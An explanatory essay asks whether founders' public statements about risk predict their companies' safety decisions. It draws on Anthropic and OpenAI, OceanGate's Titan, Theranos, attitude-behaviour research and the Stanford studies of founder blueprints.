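# Do founders' stated worldviews predict the safety decisions of technology companies?

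## The question and the steps between a statement and a decision

Founders of technology companies often say in public how dangerous they think their technology is, what they care about most and how they plan to handle the risk. Investors, regulators, customers and job applicants use those remarks to guess what the company will do when the safer choice is slower or more expensive. The guess matters for any company whose product can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, whether it works on biotechnology or artificial intelligence (AI). Many recent examples come from AI, where several founders have warned that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe.

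Outsiders rely on such remarks because they have little other information. They cannot attend the meetings where managers decide whether a product is safe enough to ship, and company publications rarely provide what they are missing. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which reviewed what the world's 1,000 largest companies publish about AI risks, estimated that 62% of them, and 32% of the largest 100, publicly acknowledge none. Some companies do discuss AI in the annual reports they file with the US securities regulator, but *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that these discussions are mostly broad, hypothetical boilerplate. A founder's essay or long interview seems more informative by comparison.

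When Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, supporters and critics read the same founders' words and expected opposite things of the company. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. On its website for investors, Anthropic placed a letter from the founders ahead of the financial figures. The day before trading began, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which alleges that the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision.

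### Founders, worldviews and safety decisions

A founder is someone who helped start a company and decide its purpose. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft but did not found it, so his opinions did not shape the company at its start.

A founder's stated worldview is what that person has said in public or in writing about how dangerous a technology is, what matters most and what should be done. For example, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely has collected this and many other remarks by technology executives about AI and extinction.

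A safety decision is a choice in which a company trades risk to others against speed, money or capability. Anthropic made one when it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The term isn't praise, so a company that ships on schedule over an engineer's objection has also made a safety decision.

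### Four kinds of statement

When asked in a 2016 interview whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), answered "More hysterical". He argued that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors, so blocking it was "probably one of the worst things you can do" for the world. He also compared people who fear AI to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes, and said that "people developed planes first and then took care of flight safety".

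That answer contains three claims, and a listener could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The remark about hysteria is a belief about how dangerous the technology is. The remark about blocking progress is a value judgment that ranks the lives AI might save above the harm it might do. The airplane comparison is a theory of how a company should handle danger: build first and fix problems as they appear.

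A promise is another kind of statement. Zuckerberg made none, but Anthropic made one in 2023 when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to what its models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

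Most arguments about founders don't separate these steps. A belief about danger settles very little about what the company will do, but these arguments usually treat it as decisive. In June 2015, while helping to start OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime there would be great companies. According to Lovely, Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". If the report is right, Page agrees with the worriers about the danger but differs from them over values. Anthropic's founders share the worry but hold another theory of action. The company describes it as a "race to the top", in which a careful developer shows that it can succeed commercially and rivals then have to compete on safety.

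Even a numerical estimate can be misread. Amodei is well known for a 10% to 25% chance of doom, which Nolan gives as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But the estimate Amodei gave in October 2023 covered anything going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", including misuse by people or nations and conflict that AI might provoke. A year later, when an interviewer asked for an updated figure, Amodei declined to give one and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". That remark is about what to do, and someone could make it without having lowered the estimate, so it doesn't show that the fear had faded.

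Promises are the easiest to check because, unlike beliefs, they can be counted as kept or not kept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised, among other things, to publish a framework for handling severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so.

### Predicting a decision and causing it

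"Founders' beliefs matter" can mean that their statements predict a company's decisions or that their beliefs cause them. A statement *predicts* a decision if knowing the statement improves a forecast. For example, someone who has read the founder's letters would guess better, over many decisions, than someone who knows only the company's size, industry and legal position. A belief *causes* a decision if the company would have chosen differently had the founder believed something else and all other conditions been the same.

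A founder's stated worldview can predict a company's safety decisions without causing them. For example, a software company might sell to hospitals, which prefer cautious suppliers. The founder therefore talks a great deal about danger, and the company delays risky releases because the hospitals would otherwise cancel their contracts. Someone who forecast delays from the founder's talk would be right, but the hospitals' preference causes both the talk and the delays. If the founder privately stopped worrying about danger, the company would still delay the same releases.

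A founder's belief can also affect a decision without helping anyone predict it. A founder's alarm may lead to a delay even if the founder never voiced it. If every founder in an industry says much the same thing, their statements cannot help anyone tell the companies apart, even if each founder sincerely acts on them. AI comes close to this, since the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe. The same belief may also push founders in opposite directions. Fear of the technology may make one founder slow down and another hurry to build it before someone worse does. The fear would influence both founders, but knowing that a founder had it would not help predict which choice that founder would make.

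An investor who wants to know whether a product will ship in March needs only a correlation, but a regulator or director deciding whether to leave a founder in control needs to know whether the founder's beliefs cause the company's decisions, because the purpose of founder control is to let those beliefs affect what the company does. A correlation can also easily stop holding when conditions change. In the hospital example, the forecast fails once the company finds customers who do not care about safety.

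Reputation is a poor substitute for either kind of evidence. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI warning that the safeguards on a new model might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic told customers that its new models would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Anyone guessing from the founders' images would probably have swapped the two announcements. (Fewer interruptions may only mean more accurate filters, so this is weak evidence about which product was safer.)

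### Five steps from statement to decision

The inference from "the founder said this" to "the company will do that" needs five things to be true.

1. **The statement reflects a belief.** Founders have other reasons to talk about danger. It may draw recruits or make the product sound powerful. That motive probably does not explain everything in AI, because in Lovely's collection the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly play the danger down, and they have products to sell too. The audience does seem to matter. Asked for a worst case in January 2023, Altman answered "Lights out for all of us"; that May, answering a similar question from senators under oath, Altman did not mention extinction. Readers also disagree about what a founder's company has conveyed. Nolan thought the risk warnings in Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus were perhaps the wildest any company going public had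 issued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same document, concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

2. **The founder builds the belief into the company.** Employees write the tests and review the products, so a belief that stays in the founder's head changes little. Founders can hire people who share it, set up teams to act on it or write it into the company's legal purpose. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, its interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. Sociologists study how such early choices take hold under the name of imprinting.

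3. **The belief persists.** Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and most of them never worked in the small group of safety researchers that started it. A contributor to *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that any company of more than ten people needs constant effort to maintain its culture, since hiring becomes far harder if only the like-minded qualify. Founders change their minds as well, sometimes for good reasons.

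4. **The founder still has the power to act on it.** Shareholders, directors and courts can all get in the way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, a special share gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. But a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects most of the board. Mowshowitz's reading is that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Anyone forecasting from what one founder says therefore has to know how the other six would vote, and in some cases the trustees and the staff.

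5. **The belief survives when safety costs money or market position.** Before then, caution is cheap and nearly every company can profess it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, puts the test to investors in a practical form: find out whether the authority to pause a release would outlast a missed revenue target. Competition applies the same pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its 2023 policy, and as Purnell, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, reported, it would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes in an account of the change.

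The February revision is harder to interpret than either side tends to admit. A founder who had stopped caring about safety would have approved it, but so would one who cared as much as ever and had concluded that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. To tell which was the case, outsiders would need evidence about what the company gives up for safety when it doesn't risk losing the lead to a rival.

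A break at any step weakens the forecast. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about one time in three. That figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. For example, founders who keep voting control can also keep hiring people who share their worldview. When a step breaks, the founder's statement no longer adds information, so the forecaster should fall back on what similar companies usually do rather than assume the company will behave recklessly. Calculating how far a statement should shift the forecast from that baseline requires evidence on each step.

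How well a statement predicts a decision also depends on the kind of statement. A belief about danger doesn't imply any particular decision without a theory of what to do about the danger, so it can lead to a surprising decision even when every step between the two holds. A promise is more specific because it commits the company to an action, and it can influence the decision even if the founder never meant it, provided employees or journalists hold the company to it.

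### The rival explanation

A competing account holds that law, competitors and owners determine a company's safety decisions, whoever founded it. On this view, if a fearful founder and an optimistic one faced the same laws, competitors and investors, their companies would behave much alike after a few years. The account can also explain why founders' statements sometimes seem to predict decisions, because the pressures that shape what a company does also shape what its founders find it useful to say.

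Some recent safety decisions have been similar across companies whose founders hold very different views of the danger. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Companies can also converge on caution. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to rising alarm among researchers, including a July letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees.

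Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits less well. The company, like the others, had sought defense work, but it refused the government's terms. As a result, the president issued an order against its products, and the company entered a court fight that was still going on when it sold its shares.

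## When what people say predicts what they do

A founder's statements help a forecaster only if people tend to act on the views they express. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this since the 1930s, mostly in ordinary people making everyday choices.

In the best-known early study, published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned the couple away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all 251 and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

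Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere's study is usually misread as showing that people don't do what they say. They argue that LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act and doubted that a questionnaire could measure it. The letter also asked about a whole group in the abstract, while the clerk was dealing with a particular couple and their American companion. Someone other than the clerk may have answered the letter. A founder's interview has a similar weakness as evidence, because it usually concerns a technology in general, while the later decision concerns one product with a deadline.

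In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research on attitudes and behavior and concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, 2017). His article started a long dispute, and later reviews that covered more studies found a stronger link. Kraus's *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995) pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict future behavior.

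*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior, where 0 means that knowing the attitude doesn't improve a forecast and 1 means that the forecast is perfect. Differences in attitude therefore account for about 17% of the differences in behavior (the correlation squared), which is useful for forecasting but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

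The figure for founders' safety decisions is probably lower than 0.41. That average applies to behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure, and the same analysis found that attitudes predict behavior less well when either is higher. Delaying a product is hard, and customers and investors push against it. *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993), a review of 240 studies, found a similar average of 0.42, but attitudes predicted whether people would help or harm others less well than whether they would approach or avoid something. Safety decisions are largely about harm to others. These studies also measured what individuals did themselves, whereas a company's decision depends on many people.

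Kraus found that attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, had held them steadily and had direct experience of the subject. An opinion a founder has repeated for ten years while working on the technology is therefore a better predictor than one improvised on stage. Kraus also found higher correlations between attitudes and behavior in studies that let people report their own behavior. A company's own account of its conduct is likewise likely to match what its founder professes, so inspections or court records are a better basis for judging that conduct when they exist.

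### Specificity match

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that many early studies found little connection between attitudes and behavior because they compared attitudes with behaviors that didn't correspond to them. Any behavior involves an action, a target, a context and a time. For example, a company might postpone (action) the release of a new model (target) after it fails a test (context) this spring (time). An attitude to "safety" specifies none of these, so there is little reason to expect it to predict the postponement. Specificity match is the degree to which a statement and the behavior it is meant to predict concern the same action, target, context and time.

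Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, compared how well general and specific attitudes predicted women's use of the contraceptive pill over two years. General attitudes to birth control had a correlation of 0.08 with pill use, equivalent to explaining less than 1% of the variation. Attitudes to using the pill had a correlation of 0.57, equivalent to about 32%.

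The women who favored birth control in general but did not take the pill weren't hypocrites, because someone can approve of birth control and still use another method, want a baby or worry about side effects. Similarly, a founder can sincerely care about safety and still believe that a particular test is useless.

An earlier family-planning study, *Population psychology*, shows what else goes into a choice. It surveyed 270 married women in the American Midwest and predicted their intentions from two quantities. For the first, the researchers took each consequence a woman expected, multiplied how likely she thought it was by how good or bad she considered it, and added up the results. The second combined what she believed other people wanted her to do with how much she wished to comply. Together the two explained an average of 60% of the variance in intentions. By that reasoning, two founders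 who dread an accident equally could choose differently because one thinks the accident less likely, or cares more about what investors expect. (Intentions are also easier to predict than behavior, because nothing has yet got in the way.)

General attitudes predict a pattern of behavior across many situations better than they predict any single act, because the peculiarities of each situation partly cancel out. A founder's broad views may therefore help predict the pattern of a company's next fifty safety decisions but be almost no use for predicting the next one.

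### Stockton Rush and certification

Stockton Rush, who co-founded and ran the submersible company OceanGate, held an unusually specific view about safety. Operators often have a vessel "classed", meaning an independent society, such as the American Bureau of Shipping, checks its design and construction against detailed standards. Rush didn't want Titan classed. OceanGate had built the carbon-fiber submersible to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

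The most useful early evidence comes from a private meeting. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He also urged the company to have the American Bureau of Shipping inspect and certify it, according to the magazine Outside. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush then told a two-hour meeting that the company had hired Lochridge for exactly this attention to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the right way to proceed was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him four days later.

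BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said* reports that Rush also said at the same meeting, "No-one is dying under my watch". A forecaster should have ignored this assurance, because any operator would give it and it commits the company to nothing. The remark about Lochridge's approach was worth keeping because it concerned the tests and checks that OceanGate was about to decide on.

Rush's company made the case publicly a year later. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) argued that most accidents come from operator error, which classing does not assess, and that educating outsiders about every new idea before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". The post came too late to predict Lochridge's dismissal, but it preceded another safety decision. After a pilot found a crack in Titan's hull in May 2019, OceanGate built a second hull. It could have had the new hull classed but never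 did, as the post would have led readers to expect.

The same forecaster would have done worse on related decisions. OceanGate had its first submersible, Antipodes, classed, so it had no fixed objection to classing. Hostility to outside checks also didn't determine how the company handled the crack in the hull. A former OceanGate director told investigators that Rush wanted to grind the crack out and dive again within three weeks, and the company put the damaged hull back in the water for a systems test in August. But in October it paid for a pressure test at a facility in Maryland, then retired the hull without taking it to the Titanic.

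The US Coast Guard concluded that the primary cause of the disaster was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance, and that the company had used firings and the threat of them to discourage employees from raising concerns. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) faulted the engineering process and the company's analysis of data from its hull sensors. OceanGate had written in its post that these sensors were a safeguard no classed submersible had, and that they could reveal a compromised hull well before it became life-threatening. An engineer who had worked on the system testified that it was meant to inform decisions between dives and could not predict a failure during one.

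Rush's views on certification did predict what the company did about certification, but it is harder to say whether they caused it. According to the Coast Guard, Rush first tried to work within the rules, and abandoned that approach after several local Coast Guard offices blocked requests to carry paying passengers on Antipodes. OceanGate then relabeled its passengers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". The company was short of money and needed their fees. Rush's philosophy of innovation may have partly served to justify a business that could not operate under the rules.

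Statements this specific also come close to announcing the decision. When a founder explains why a vessel will not be classed, a forecaster needs very little psychology to predict what the company will do. But investors and regulators mostly have to work with broader statements made years earlier.

### Elizabeth Holmes and a general mission

Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, professed the much broader aim of helping patients. The Washington Post (2016) wrote that Theranos "promised to revolutionize blood testing".

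In late 2015 inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories, examined Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California. The regulator wrote to the company on January 25, 2016 that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", as Nusca (2016) reported. "Immediate jeopardy" is a legal term for violations that have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury, harm or death. The inspectors found the laboratory deficient in five areas: hematology (the study of blood), analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff.

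The jeopardy finding concerned hematology, including a test of how quickly blood clots. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a deficiency in that category. Theranos submitted corrections, but Dark Daily (2016) reported that the regulator rejected them in March because they were not credible evidence that the danger had ended. The regulator proposed sanctions, including a two-year ban on Holmes.

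Holmes may still have wanted to help patients, but the mission was compatible with almost anything a laboratory might do. A founder who believed that cheap, early testing would save many lives could have spent heavily on quality control, or opened the laboratory sooner and fixed its problems later. The people running the 17,000 other laboratories would presumably have stated the same aim, and about 99.5% of those laboratories had no hematology deficiency, so nobody could have used the mission to identify the dangerous ones. A promise to withhold results from any machine that failed its quality checks would have been more informative.

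### What the remembered cases leave out

One objection to using Rush and Holmes is that people remember both because they ended badly, and a bad ending makes a good story whatever the founder said beforehand. The implosion seems to confirm the danger of Rush's scorn for outside checks, while the inspection seems to show that Holmes was a hypocrite when she promised to help people. Someone who studied only disasters could therefore find support both for believing founders and for disbelieving them, and would learn nothing about how often either is right.

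The missing cases are mostly uneventful. Dockwalk, a yachting publication, notes that safe journeys remain the norm in the submersible industry. Patrick Lahey of Triton Submarines argues that independent review improves new designs, and Triton followed that advice. He told a congressional committee about a 2019 certification dive, nearly 11 kilometers down in the Mariana Trench, with a surveyor from the classification society DNV. The submersible had made more than 100 dives below 6,000 meters. Lahey's statements and Triton's conduct agree here too, but Triton was also selling certified submersibles, so commercial interest could explain both. Adding one good company to two bad ones still doesn't produce a sample that supports general conclusions.

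A fair sample would cover every company founded in an industry during a given period, including those that failed quietly or never had an accident. Researchers would collect what each founder said before the decisions in question, and people who did not know how the companies turned out would rate the statements for content and specificity. The researchers would then check what each company decided on a question they all faced, such as whether to seek certification when the law did not require it. Counting decisions is better than counting accidents, because accidents are partly luck. Titan was never classed, yet it reached the depth of the Titanic 13 times before the dive that destroyed it. The researchers would also test whether the statements improve a forecast that already uses each company's size, finances and legal position.

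### Audience and timing

Even a specific statement doesn't predict conduct if it was never meant to guide it. OceanGate's safety manual required the crew to cancel a dive after three "strikes", each a significant safety issue. The rule was almost perfectly specific about the action and the circumstances, but Coast Guard investigators found no dive that the company had ever canceled for that reason, and no consistent record of strikes.

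What a company says it believes also depends on its audience. In March 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter to Rush, usually credited to the Marine Technology Society (2018), although the society never formally sent it. They complained that OceanGate promised in its marketing that Titan would meet or exceed the standards of DNV-GL, a classification society, but did not appear to intend to follow them. Two months earlier, Rush had told senior staff the opposite of what customers were reading. In December slides for operators of research vessels, OceanGate (2019) listed Titan as "not currently classed" but said it was working with Lloyd's Register to class its next submersible. In 2021 a lawyer for the company falsely told a federal court that Titan was registered in the Bahamas.

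OceanGate was franker in the document that customers signed before diving. It stated that no regulatory body had certified the submersible, and it mentioned death nine times. The warning protected OceanGate from lawsuits, so the company had a reason to be candid about certification. It had no such reason to be candid about experience, and the same document referred to "fewer than 90 dives" when the hull in use had made only 35. To judge any statement, it helps to ask what the speaker stood to gain from that audience. Investors want to hear about growth, recruits about purpose and regulators about compliance. A statement that would harm the speaker if made insincerely (a costly signal) deserves more trust than one that pleases its audience and requires no sacrifice.

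People lack some of these motives when they write in private, which is why the private papers of OpenAI's founders attract so much interest. But people also write to persuade themselves or to try out a position they later drop, so a diary entry is better evidence of what someone was thinking that week than of what they will do three years later.

The date of a statement matters as much as its audience. Rush's best-known lines are late ones. In 2021 he made the remark about being remembered for the rules you break, and IMarEST's *Titan tragedy investigation set to change industry* traces "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating" to 2022. Rush had dismissed Lochridge years before he said either. A forecaster in 2013 would have found a founder who talked about making deep-sea exploration cheaper and whose company put a retired Coast Guard admiral on its board. The later lines read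 like a plan Rush had followed from the start only because they were quoted together after the implosion.

Founders also revise their own histories. Once a company has succeeded or failed, its founders, employees and biographers know which early remarks mattered, and they repeat those and forget the rest. If Titan's hull had lasted, writers might have told the 2018 meeting as a story about a visionary and a timid subordinate. When investigators interviewed the retired admiral after five people had died, he still called Rush a pioneer and a hero.

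## How founders' ideas become part of a company

A founder's statements from years ago can help predict employees' decisions today if the employees share the founder's ideas and follow routines based on them. Sociologists have studied how this happens, mostly by looking at how start-ups hire and manage people.

### Imprinting

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organizations keep characteristics of the period in which they were founded. Later researchers called this imprinting, the word biologists use for the way a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik define it as a process in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps those features even when the surroundings change a great deal.

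Persistence is the hardest condition to establish. If a company has always sold to cautious customers such as hospitals, nobody can tell whether its caution is an imprint or a response to those customers until the customers change.

In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, the management scholar Edgar Schein (1983) described how entrepreneurs create a company's culture and pass their assumptions on to employees who may never have spoken to them. In his account, they do this through whom they hire, what conduct they reward, what they pay attention to and how they react in a crisis. If a founder asks about the launch date at every meeting and never about the test results, the staff will conclude that the launch date matters more. OceanGate's employees probably learned more about the company's approach to safety from David Lochridge's dismissal than from the three-strikes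 rule in its manual.

Anyone checking whether a founder's concern about safety has become part of the company should therefore look at promotions and budgets before the mission statement. But Schein argued from examples, which can show how a founder's ideas might spread, and finding out how often they do requires a sample of companies.

### Asking founders for their blueprints

For the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, identified 676 technology companies in Silicon Valley that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250 of them, and 100 took part in 1994. The companies worked on computers, software, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Because they all came from one region and one broad sector, they faced much the same labor market and state laws, so those conditions could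 not explain the differences between them.

Trained students interviewed a founder of each company for about an hour, as well as the current chief executive and a senior manager responsible for personnel. They asked whether the founder had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" and let the founder steer the conversation. Roughly two-thirds of the founders could describe some kind of blueprint for managing people, and almost half had a very clear one. Some named a company they had wanted to copy or avoid. Others rejected the idea of a blueprint. "Models are a source of failure for start-ups," one said, arguing that a company has to succeed before it can have a model of its own. At about a third of the companies, a forecaster would therefore have had no founder's blueprint to use.

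The researchers went through the transcripts and found that the answers differed in three respects:

- *Attachment* is what the founder expected to keep people at the company. It could be an emotional bond (which the researchers called love), interesting work or money.
- *Selection* is whom the founder wanted to hire: people with the skills for an immediate task, people with long-term potential or people who would fit in.
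- *Control* is how the founder meant to make sure the work got done. Some relied on colleagues and company culture, some on professional standards, some on formal procedures and some on watching over people themselves.

These answers can combine in 36 ways, but a few combinations recurred. The 1996 paper sorted them into four models: star, engineering, commitment and factory. Later papers replaced the factory model with bureaucracy and autocracy. In *The Company They Keep*, Burton (2001) counted how many of 154 companies from an enlarged sample exactly matched each of the five resulting models.

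| Model | What keeps employees | Whom the founder hires | What controls the work | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | People who fit in | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
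| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | The boss's direct oversight | 3.9% |

The other 43% matched none of the five models, although nearly all of them differed from at least one model by only one answer. The engineering share is probably too high, because the coders used a default when a founder would not say which of several answers mattered most (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001, *Labor Pains*). The defaults were interesting work, skills and control by colleagues, which together make up the engineering model, so some founders coded as "engineering" may simply have given vague answers.

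### What the blueprints predicted

In the 1996 paper, Baron and colleagues recorded when each company adopted each of 25 personnel practices, and compared companies of similar size in the same industry. The founder's model was related to when companies adopted 18 of the practices. Within two years, companies whose founders wanted a family feeling were the most likely to run background checks on recruits, hold orientation programs and organize regular social events. Star companies, which depend on a few scientists, were the most likely to offer stock options and to have agreements protecting their intellectual property or stopping employees from joining competitors.

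Some of these results could be luck. The researchers compared three models with the factory model on each practice, making 75 comparisons in all, and counted results that would occur by chance one time in ten. Chance would produce seven or eight apparent effects, but they found about 30. The pattern is partly due to factory founders, who saw employment as an exchange of labor for money and were slow to adopt almost any practice. Growth mattered at least as much as the founder's ideas, since companies adopted most of the practices faster as they got bigger.

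The same paper also reports that star, engineering and commitment companies hired their first full-time personnel manager at eight or more times the rate of factory companies. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for how the founder had planned to compete. A founder who planned to win a technology race needed someone to recruit scarce engineers, whatever he or she believed about how to treat people.

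Founders' preferences could also give way to outside pressure. One founder and an assistant handled all personnel matters until the company had more than 300 employees. They hired a full-time personnel manager only after the company lost out on a major government contract because it did not comply with equal-employment rules.

The project's most useful result for forecasting concerns managerial intensity, meaning how much management and administration a company has for its size. *Building the iron cage* (Baron and colleagues, 1999) found that companies whose founders had a bureaucratic model later had higher managerial intensity than otherwise similar companies, and the contrast with commitment companies was especially clear. The founder's original model predicted managerial intensity at the time of the study, while the current chief executive's model did not.

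The ideas a company started with can predict its structure better than the ideas of the person now running it, probably because structure changes slowly. A new chief executive can quickly announce plans for a leaner company, but removing administrators and the procedures they wrote takes longer. If safety works the same way, a founder's early views should help predict whether a company has a large safety team with real authority. They should be less helpful for predicting whether it delays a particular release, because a company can reverse that decision without dismantling a department.

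### Companies that changed their blueprint

Many blueprints did not last. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared the founder's blueprint with the chief executive's at 156 companies. The two matched at 60% of companies by one of the paper's counts and at about half by another. In the smaller sample of *Labor Pains*, the blueprint was unchanged at 64% of companies where a founder was still chief executive and at 24% of the rest. Some companies may therefore keep the founder's blueprint because a founder still runs them, rather than because it left a lasting imprint.

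Changing the blueprint seems to have harmed companies. More employees left companies that changed it, and the departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees. The researchers called this "old guard disenchantment". Higher turnover was in turn associated with slower revenue growth.

Hannan and colleagues then followed the companies until June 2001. Those that had changed blueprint failed at about three times the rate of those that had not, after adjusting for industry, revenue, funding and the state of the market. Hiring a chief executive from outside, without changing the blueprint, made no appreciable difference to the failure rate. Neither kind of change clearly affected a company's chance of going public. Among the 42 companies that went public after joining the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed blueprint under existing management.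 The researchers calculate that after three years a company that kept its blueprint would be worth almost six times as much as one that changed it. That estimate is hard to take literally, because the sample was small and the period included the dot-com boom and crash.

The link between blueprint changes and failure rests on only 28 failures, and trouble may have caused the changes. The researchers partly address this second problem. They measured the blueprints before the failures occurred, and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted which companies would change. But Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that such changes were "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure". Interviews with founders and chief executives also suggested that investors sometimes pushed for tighter controls when money was short. A company running out of cash might therefore change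 its blueprint and then fail because of the cash shortage rather than the change.

If changing the blueprint does cause the damage, that would help explain why founders' ideas persist. People who joined because of the original arrangement leave when it changes, and executives who expect this will hesitate to change it. A company that recruits people who care about safety may gain the same kind of protection. That protection would be fragile, though, because once those people have left, there is nobody inside to object to the next change.

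An expensive-looking ideal does not necessarily sink a company. Commentators in the 1990s widely pronounced the commitment model dead in Silicon Valley, where engineers changed jobs constantly, yet none of the 11 or so companies that started with it failed. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 18% of all the companies failed, and at that rate a group of 11 would escape entirely about one time in nine.)

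### Memory, managers and survivors

The Stanford researchers acknowledged that founders described their original ideas years later and may have revised them to fit what the company became. At 82% of the companies in the 1996 study, however, someone else supplied the information about personnel practices, so one person's storytelling could not easily have produced the match between founders' ideas and those practices. The result on managerial intensity is also evidence against such revision. If people had been adjusting their accounts to fit the company around them, chief executives' descriptions of its present should have matched it better than founders' recollections of its past, but they did not.

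A harder problem is that the researchers relied on managers and did not survey ordinary employees, so they knew that a company had an orientation program but not whether anyone learned anything from it. This matters a great deal for safety, since a company can adopt a review procedure and then ignore the reviewers.

The study also included only companies that had survived long enough to be sampled. Baron and colleagues replied that their sample was hardly a set of stable survivors, since by May 1996 seven of the 100 companies had closed or left the area and another 14 had merged or been bought. But those figures leave out companies that failed before 1994. If putting caution ahead of revenue causes some start-ups to fail in their first few years, a study like this one would miss the founders who took safety most seriously.

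### Identity, ideology and former employers

In 2011, Emmanuelle Fauchart and Marc Gruber asked how founders saw themselves and what they thought a company was for, which is closer to a worldview than a plan for managing staff is. Some founders mainly wanted to build a profitable business, some wanted to serve a community they belonged to, and some wanted to advance a cause. These identities were associated with different early strategies, including which customers the founders chose to serve. This suggests that founders' statements of purpose may be informative about a company's early strategy. But founders make most of the early choices themselves, so the finding doesn't show that their purpose still influences the company once they are no longer personally involved.

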